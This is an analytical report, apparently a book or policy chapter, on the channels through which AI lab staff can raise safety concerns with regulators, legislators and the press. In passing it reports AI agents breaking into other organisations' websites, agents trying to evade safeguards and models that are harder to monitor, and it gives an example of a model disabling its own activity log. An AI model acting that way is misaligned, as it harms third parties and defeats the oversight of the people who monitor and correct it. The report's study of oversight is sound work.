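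James's office relies on several laws, and a report is more useful if it fits one of them:

- The SHIELD Act requires companies that hold New Yorkers' personal data to take reasonable care of it. An insider could use it to report that an AI agent had access to customer records without proper controls.
- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, fits the summer's break-ins. Mondaq reports that the office intends to seek civil remedies under it.
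- The office's general powers cover deceptive business practices and repeated illegal conduct. They would fit a company that promised the public one kind of safety test and ran another.
- The RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Until then, a warning that a model helps users make a pathogen fits none of these well, unless the company has said publicly that the model does not do this. The RAISE Act will help because it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents of critical harm to the state within 72 hours of discovering them (Orrick, 2026). California allows 15 days. A shorter deadline makes it easier for an employee to see that her company has missed it, although companies can still dispute whether an event qualifies.

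The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Alston & Bird, a law firm, says the department will write rules on safety and incident reporting for large developers, charge them fees and publish an annual report, and its authority will extend beyond companies in finance. From 2027 an insider can therefore write to the department or the attorney general. The attorney general, who can sue, is the better recipient for evidence that a company has broken the rules, while the department, which writes the rules, is better for evidence that they miss a danger.

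On 17 November James announced a unit to do this work, called AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET). According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will lead the office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, draft policy proposals and provide technical expertise for other investigations. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported ten days later that the office was still looking for attorneys to staff the unit.

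The unit will also need engineers. A lawyer can establish that a company's logs contradict its public statements, but may not know which logs to request or whether a gap in them is serious. Until the unit has engineers, an insider who can explain the documents may be as useful to it as the documents themselves.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February 2026 that his office was building an AI accountability programme, according to EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, which summarises a Reuters interview.

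### Has a staff report led an attorney general to act?

No attorney general has publicly credited an action against an AI company to a confidential report from its staff.

The broadest state inquiry before the summer's break-ins began on 12 June 2026, when a coalition that included New York and Colorado subpoenaed OpenAI. The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* reports that the states wanted internal documents on user data, the safety of minors and advertising. OpenAI's reply mentioned "what families have gone through", which suggests that parents' complaints were an important cause. The article does not mention an insider. Staff know more than parents about how a company handles data, so an employee might have supplied some of the detail, but the states had enough reason to act without an insider's report.

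The Legal 500 describes the same pattern elsewhere. Many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have sued or are considering suing over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. They have mostly used consumer protection law. Customers and victims can report such harms to an attorney general themselves, so an employee's report is most useful when the harm has not happened yet or the victim doesn't know who caused it.

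The best-known report by an AI company employee to an American regulator went to the FTC. According to Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, a Microsoft software engineer told the agency and Microsoft's board in 2024 that the Copilot Designer image generator was producing violent pictures, some of which included children. He had repeatedly asked for warnings and restrictions, but Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. Cortese and colleagues mention no FTC action in response. The engineer also gave his letter to CNBC, so the case is weak evidence of how the FTC handles confidential reports.

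More insiders might report to the states if the states paid them. Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, an Associated Press story from October 2026, says the New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines on AI companies that break the law. A share of a large fine could replace a lost salary, but an insider whose evidence led to a court order without a fine would get nothing.

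The official who invited a report may also leave office before it is resolved. The Legal 500 counts thirteen new state attorneys general who will take office in January 2027, some of whom campaigned on AI safety. The change could help or hurt an insider with an open complaint.

### How to report to the EU AI Office

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which helps insiders at AI companies find legal advice, describes it in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) as the first channel of its kind in the world. AIWI commented on drafts of the channel's policies, so it has some reason to view the channel favourably, but it says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

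Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The reporter checks that she has a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members all qualify.
2. She writes her report in any official EU language and attaches documents. She may leave out her name.
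3. She returns to a secure inbox, where the office confirms receipt within seven working days. Within fourteen, it tells her whether the matter is one it can handle.
4. She answers any follow-up questions through the same inbox, still without giving her name.
5. The office tells her what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Neither an attorney general nor the SEC makes a comparable promise to an American insider. The deadlines matter to anyone deciding whether to go public, because after three months she will either have an answer or know that the office has missed its deadline.

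The European Commission has both a whistleblower tool and an *AI Act Complaint Tool*, and a lab employee needs to pick the right one. The complaint tool requires a name and contact details, and it does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. A safety researcher at OpenAI who used it by mistake to report a breach of those duties would give up her anonymity for a complaint the tool does not accept. There is also a form for companies that build products on another company's model, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

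AIWI says that three members of staff receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before they pass identifying information to anyone else. The company could still work out who she is. If only four people have seen a test result and the AI Office asks the company about it, the company can narrow its search to those four. She can reduce the risk by describing the problem in general terms and telling the office which wider set of documents would contain the proof.

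Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected reports of AI Act breaches. Before then, confidentiality was the main safeguard, unless the same facts broke another EU law that the directive already covered. According to AIWI, the directive protects only people whose contracts are under EU law. A Californian may use the tool but has to rely on its confidentiality. Section 1102.5 would be a weak fallback because it covers violations of federal, state or local law, which a breach of the AI Act alone is not. If the same facts show that her company misled investors, she could also file separately with the SEC.

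The European Commission has not said how many reports its AI Act whistleblower tool has received. Its description of the tool, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, invites reports of harmful practices as well as violations, so the total would include some that the AI Office has no power to act on.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

For the reporting tool's first eight months, the AI Office could do little about the reports it received. Companies had owed duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could investigate them, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026.

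Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how a case can escalate. The AI Office asks the company for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

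The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, while SB 53's highest penalty is $1 million per violation. Help Net Security quotes Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. An employee trying to prevent harm would usually prefer such an order to a fine.

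The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern models that a provider has put on the EU market, so a company could dispute whether they cover a model it uses only in its own laboratories in California. Staff often know most about these unreleased models. A report will be easier to act on if it ties the problem to a product Europeans can use, for example by showing that the released model came from the same training run or that the company applied the same monitoring to both.

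The office is also small, with 36 people in the unit responsible for the new powers in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It has outside help from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An insider could therefore raise a concern by writing directly to a panel member, although her protection would be less certain than if she used the tool.

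### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office used its powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq dates them to Saturday 29 August, the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, posted about them on LinkedIn. The office probably sent them on the 24th and announced them five days later.

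The EU's requests for information went to more than 30 companies and concerned safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), an AFP story. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

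Sources disagree about whether the requests were binding. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa story, calls them binding. Mätzler says the documents were titled "Simple request for information", and that for some AI systems a company doesn't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq says that for general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a company that doesn't respond. On the five-step scale, this counts as a formal inquiry.

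There is no sign that a staff report prompted the requests. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before the public knew. Many of the copyright requests went to companies that had failed to publish a summary of their training data, an omission anyone could see. But a questionnaire to 30 companies would also be a good way to hide a tip about one of them. If an insider had told the AI Office about poor monitoring at her company, the office could have asked every company about its monitoring, and her employer would have had no reason to suspect her.

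*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission next asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which was the subject of Korbak's internal warnings and of the press leak at OpenAI that the three dismissed researchers denied causing.

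The timing and subject fit, so staff concerns probably influenced that question, most likely through the press. A report through the whistleblower tool could have had the same effect, and the Commission would have had to keep it confidential. Researchers outside the companies had also been worried about this problem for some time, so the Commission might have asked anyway.

In a Rhein-Zeitung story, Virkkunen said industry claims that AI might wipe out humanity could be part of the marketing, and that a company that thinks its system is very dangerous should not sell it. A confidential report is less open to this suspicion, because nobody can use a secret warning to advertise a product.

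It is uncertain whether the office will go beyond asking questions. A Commission official told Soares that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In November several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. Insiders could do some of that checking with little effort, since an engineer who has read her company's answer to the Commission can say which parts are wrong.

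### Can staff report to UK AISI or CAISI?

UK AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with their developers. Neither is a regulator, and neither is known to run a channel for reports from lab staff. An employee can still write to them or speak to a tester she knows, but the law treats the two institutes differently.

In the UK, the easiest way to get legal protection for reporting a concern outside the company is to go to a "prescribed person", a body or official on a list that ministers keep under section 43F of the Employment Rights Act 1996. AISI was not on the list in 2025, and there is no sign that ministers have added it since. Although AISI belongs to a government department, AI lab staff cannot rely on the section on disclosures to ministers, which covers only workers whose employer is a government appointee or a body of such appointees.

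A researcher at a London lab who goes to AISI therefore has to meet the conditions for telling an outsider. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain. Usually, she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence if she does. A tribunal must also find the disclosure reasonable, taking into account whom she told, and it should be more likely to accept a disclosure to AISI than one to a newspaper. But she'll learn whether she met the conditions only after her employer has punished her and she has sued.

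Section 43J voids a confidentiality clause to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. If her talk with AISI turns out to be unprotected, the clause still applies and the company can sue her for breaking it.

She can reach the same people more safely through her MP. MPs are prescribed persons for the matters on the list, which include risks to the public from work activities, the Health and Safety Executive's area. If her concern fits that description, she can tell her MP with protection, and the MP can ask ministers to have AISI look into it. It is untested whether a dangerous model counts as such a risk, so she should get legal advice first.

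Adding AISI to the list would be simpler, because ministers can do it by order, without a new act of Parliament. It would protect staff who report there but would not oblige AISI to investigate. A broader proposal, Baroness Kramer's Protection for Whistleblowing Bill of 2022, would have created an independent Office of the Whistleblower for all industries, but it did not become law. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers, but Parliament has not passed it.

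American law gives more protection to someone who writes to CAISI, largely by accident. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Department of Commerce, so it is a government agency under section 1102.5, very probably a "federal authority" under SB 53, and a public body under New York's section 740. Staff in a state without such a law may have no protection. Grassley's bill would probably protect staff anywhere in the country who report to CAISI, but it would not require CAISI to set up a reporting channel or read what they send.

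### How an institute without powers can still cause action

AISI cannot order a company to do anything, but ministers listen to it, and it could turn an insider's tip into more persuasive evidence. For example, if an engineer told AISI that a model disables its own activity log during long tasks, AISI's testers could set the model a long task and watch the log. If the log stopped, they could report their own finding to ministers without mentioning her. Ministers would then have a government test result instead of an anonymous claim, and the report would not alert the company to a leak.

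British ministers have no general power to stop a model's release, so they would have to persuade the company, ask an existing regulator to act or propose a law. In the US, CAISI is closer to officials who can act. Its parent department imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. If CAISI had found the jailbreak that prompted them, its report would have gone to the official who signed the letter imposing the controls.

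Asking AISI to test a model helps only with faults in the model itself. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring were describing what managers did, which no test of the model would have revealed. Even where a test could reveal the fault, AISI needs the company's permission to run it before release.

An AI safety institute that takes confidential reports from a company's staff risks losing the company's cooperation. A company might accept that testers will find flaws in its models but still object to their collecting such reports. If it withdrew, the institute could test only the company's publicly available models, usually with the safety filters on, and would see problems after the public did. The institute could reasonably decide to pass any reports to a regulator and take no further part.

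Withdrawing cooperation would hurt the company too. The Indian Express reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models before release. A company that stopped cooperating soon after a staff complaint would look suspicious, and it might face binding rules instead of voluntary ones. AISI and CAISI can probably take reports from insiders more freely than their dependence on company access suggests, but neither has said publicly how it would handle one.

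### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting mandate applies to companies, and there is no sign that it takes reports from individual staff, though an employee could still write to it. The force is probably a federal authority under SB 53, but it is a presidential task force, so a president could abolish it quickly.

She would be safer writing to the FTC, an established agency that was already investigating the industry and whose chair also co-chairs the force.

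## Resigning in public and signing open letters

An insider whose concern falls outside the remit of these authorities can make it public by resigning and explaining why, or by signing an open letter with other staff. The statutes mostly don't protect her in either case, and no official has to respond. A public exit might still influence a government, because it requires a sacrifice, draws press coverage and gives legislators a witness.

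The financial cost of resigning matters because officials such as Ferguson at the FTC and Virkkunen at the European Commission suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger for their own benefit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, told Curi that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. That is a good answer to the suspicion, although he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Curi notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably kept their stock. Giving up equity is evidence that a researcher is sincere, but not that the researcher is right about the danger.

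Press coverage matters because elected officials pay attention to what voters are talking about. A legislature that wants to know what happens inside a lab also needs to hear from someone who has worked there. Employees who have resigned can testify without the risk to their jobs that current employees face, though they are usually still bound by confidentiality agreements.

### 2024: departures, a letter and a Senate hearing

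In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had come second to products. Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Other staff who worked on AI risk had left in the preceding months, including William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked losing his equity by refusing to sign the exit agreement.

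On 4 June Saunders, Kokotajlo and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former staff of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former staff of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had endorsed the letter.

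The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Staff could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by blocking vested benefits.
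2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

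The signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists, and defended going public as a fallback. Some of what they wanted now exists, such as the EU AI Office's reporting tool and SB 53's internal channels. American statutes still do not provide for the independent organisation they wanted, as Korbak's dismissal over his contacts with METR showed.

The letter addressed companies rather than governments, but Senator Grassley cited it when he wrote to OpenAI on 1 August 2024. On 17 September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard from Saunders; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

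Grassley's whistleblower bill, introduced eight months after the hearing, covered security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, which closely matches Saunders's testimony. But Leopold Aschenbrenner had been publicly criticizing OpenAI's security since June 2024, so Saunders was not the only possible source.

The letter may have had more effect in California. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some staff who report a danger that breaks no law and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The signatories had asked for something very similar 15 months earlier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published between the letter and the law, named whistleblower protections among the key ways to make AI development more transparent. Newsom had requested the report in September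 2024, the month he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Toner and Harris, two of the four Senate witnesses, reviewed a draft.

The insiders of 2024 probably contributed a little to a new law, the fourth of the five steps. Their contribution was small because Senator Wiener was trying to regulate frontier models before the letter appeared, and SB 1047 already included whistleblower provisions when Newsom vetoed it.

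### Two resignations and a letter with the bosses' names on it

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned and wrote that the "world is in peril". International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* mentions his resignation but no official reaction to it, and the resignation seems to have reached none of the five steps.

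Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract that did not restrict the use of the company's AI in autonomous weapons. His resignation drew no quick official response. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, he published an article in The Guardian in September calling for stronger controls on AI. In October he testified in New York.

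On 28 July staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools were for slowing development if it became necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

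The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, thezvi counted 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Sam Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

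The endorsements made the letter harder to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy employees. They also made signing less risky, so a signature is weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation, and an official who suspects the labs of wanting rules that favour them could read the letter as lobbying. Some signatories were still worried. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories in a copy of the launch-day list, nearly a quarter of the total, although their own bosses had signed.

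On 3 September Wiener, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and other lawmakers called for frontier companies to slow development, as Mission Local reported. Their call matches the subject of the letter, but the Hugging Face break-in was by then a national story and would have been reason enough. OpenAI and Anthropic employees had also supported Wiener's campaign for Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars. The letter drew attention but no action from the federal government, which the signatories had addressed. Dugan wrote in October, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, that the United States had brushed aside calls for global governance of AI.

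### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. When he left, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had first raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there, but decided that this too would make him complicit.

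He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. He told Curi he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his complaint: the safety work is real but inadequate to that pressure, and private companies are making such decisions alone. This warning would have been nearly useless as a confidential report, because it describes no violation for an attorney general to pursue and probably no danger specific enough for section 1107.1.

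Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, but that current models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more concerned.

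Lawmakers responded the next day, 9 September. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had spent the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of the House. Rozen, writing for Reuters, judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff because it drew in lawmakers who seldom engage with the subject.

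Cruz named the resignation himself, which is the best evidence of a link that the credit tests can offer. It is less clear how much the resignation changed, because several of that week's actions concerned something else. In a letter also dated 9 September, Senator Hawley asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and in another, Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had tried more widely to evade safeguards. House Democrats had already sent the company 23 questions in August, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

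The strongest claim made for Coxon's resignation is that it led to a bill. Cruz was working with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on legislation about catastrophic risks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the resignation largely motivated the legislation, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing the three senators together. Neither account fits the dates. IAPP relied on Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), but Gold described a bill already in the works and said only that Coxon's warning had jolted some lawmakers. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

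Coxon may have made the bill more urgent. Gold's sources thought it could appear as early as the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding standards and object to any such override. They cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as grounds in the letter, published by ARI (2026).

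A month later, Congress had still passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. So Coxon's resignation drew far more attention in Congress than any earlier one, but no other effect there can be credited to it.

The companies were using the moment too, and a resigner who helps to create demand for a law has little say over who writes it. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill. Under the draft, the federal government could block a model only if a judge agreed that it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast,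 objected that stop orders would expire after 45 days and that the draft would gut state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable", but weaker than a rival House bill. Anthropic says it had advocated these ideas since June, so the draft was not a reaction to Coxon.

### Former staff testify in New York

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. All 51 members could take part, which WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described as rare. Speaker Julie Menin had asked Coxon to testify, and Turner and Kokotajlo joined remotely.

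Besides rewarding whistleblowers, the bills would create a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems, let some injured people sue developers and require outside validation of certain systems before anyone deploys them in the city. Coxon told members that a kill switch might help in the short term, but that the world needed a slowdown in frontier development. A city council is poorly placed to bring about a slowdown, because most frontier development happens elsewhere.

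OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the New York City Council hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. When she asked the executives to estimate the risk of catastrophe, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that even 1 per cent would be unacceptable. Asked about the researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, Dwyer said she had played no part in the decision and that company policy protects staff who report safety concerns.

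On the five-step scale, the hearing counts as attention, while the subpoena counts as a small formal inquiry because it is a legal demand. Coxon's exit gave the council its best-known witness. But Menin had announced her proposals before he spoke, and much of the package, such as the right to sue, has little to do with what he had warned about.

Comparing the dates shows how much faster officials responded in September 2026 than they had before:

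| Public disclosure | Early official response on the same subject | Delay | Highest step with a plausible link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter, 4 June 2024 | Grassley cites it, 1 August 2024 | 58 days | New law, a small share in SB 53 |
| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | None reported | Not applicable | None |
| Turner's resignation, June 2026 | New York hearing, 5 October 2026 | About four months | Attention |
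| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Wiener, Bores and others call for a slowdown, 3 September 2026 | 37 days | Attention |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September 2026 | Cruz, Sanders and others, 9 September 2026 | 1 day | Attention, perhaps a formal inquiry in New York |

The fastest response has not yet led to the strongest action, but that may only be because the 2024 letter has had two more years to take effect.

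### The president's answer

President Trump publicly rejected the warnings. In September he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. AFP reports that he also dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces". His opposition matters more than the support of several senators because a president can veto a bill and directs the Commerce Department, which the Senate draft would have put in charge.

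On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The companies signed voluntarily, and no court can enforce the terms, which Trump called "morally binding".

The resignations may have contributed to the accord by making it awkward for the White House to do nothing, but the rogue-agent incidents and Amodei's call in September for a slower pace are at least as likely to have done so. If public alarm did help, it helped produce a substitute for the binding rules that the coalition had requested two weeks earlier. The Super Intelligence Force's October mandate to report incidents requires more of companies than the accord does, but it covers accidents and does not address the race that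 Coxon and the July signatories wanted to slow.

### Leaving ends access to information

An employee who resigns loses access to the company's logs, test results and meetings. In this industry, what she knows may be out of date within months. The company also loses someone who might have argued against the next risky decision.

Losing inside access matters most for someone whose evidence is specific. An engineer who knows that monitoring has failed on a particular model can tell an investigator much more while she can still see whether anyone has fixed it. The loss matters less for a warning like Coxon's, which did not depend on any one document. Colleagues who stayed could also vouch for him, as Hubinger did within hours. Former staff remain useful to officials for a long time. Kokotajlo testified more than two years after he left OpenAI, and Toner reviewed California's policy report long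 after she left OpenAI's board.

Wiblin makes a different case for quitting, arguing that governments will often be too slow and that companies fear losing the staff they need if employees decide they are working for the bad guys. On that view, resignations work by changing what companies do, and the five steps of state action would leave out most of their effect.

### Alarm without anything to enforce

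Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no "receipts". A regulator who reads that AI may kill everyone by 2030 has no specific document to request or violation to punish. An investigator could have done much more with the two OpenAI employees' reported warning about poor monitoring.

Legislators, by contrast, can act where no one has broken a law. The absence of a violation may even be a reason for them to act, since it shows that existing rules don't cover the danger. Several responded to Coxon's post in this way. Representative Ted Lieu cited it in support of his AI Kill Switch Bill, Sanders in support of a pause, and Representative Ro Khanna in support of a new federal agency. Each already had a remedy in mind, and the post gave them no basis for choosing among the three. A general warning can increase the number of votes for acting without bringing legislators any closer to agreeing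 on what to do.

### Whether repeated warnings lose force

Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739". Fortune (2026) noted that such resignations are not uncommon in the industry. Congress held a hearing in 2024, but no federal law followed. The News International was too harsh in writing that Congress had ignored Hinton, Leike and Sutskever, and Sutskever did not leave with a warning.

Coxon's warning had far more effect than Sharma's seven months earlier, though, so warnings don't simply wear out with repetition. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Coxon was repeating what insiders had said before. The difference was that AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision to leave, and the hack probably also made the public more willing to believe him. Colleagues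 still at the lab also backed him publicly, which is unusual.

Repeated warnings may still do damage if their predictions fail. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, the next researcher to resign will have a harder time being believed, even if her evidence is good.

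## Giving documents and accounts to the press

Critics of Jacob Coxon complained that he offered no evidence. An insider who has evidence can give it to a reporter without resigning first. American whistleblower statutes mostly don't protect this kind of disclosure either.

### What a reporter adds

A reporter tries to verify a claim before printing it, usually by seeing the document, finding a second source and asking the company. Politico had the text of a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, as well as three anonymous sources who knew about the effort. An Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An official who reads such a story can start from a text that the company accepts as its own.

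A reporter normally tells the company what she plans to print and when, so the company also has to confirm, deny or decline to comment by the reporter's deadline. No authority described so far promises an insider an answer that quickly. The EU AI Office comes closest, promising one within three months.

A reporter can promise not to name her source, and many American states let reporters keep that promise in court. The employer can still look for the source, as OpenAI did when it checked its researchers' phones in September 2026.

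Newspaper stories reach other insiders as well as legislators. In November 2025, three months after its story about Meta's chatbot rules, Reuters published another that drew on a cache of Meta documents. Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the agency's Meta reporting, including its work on AI and children (*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Publishing one document may encourage people to hand over more, though it is unclear whether that happened here.

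### Meta's chatbot rules

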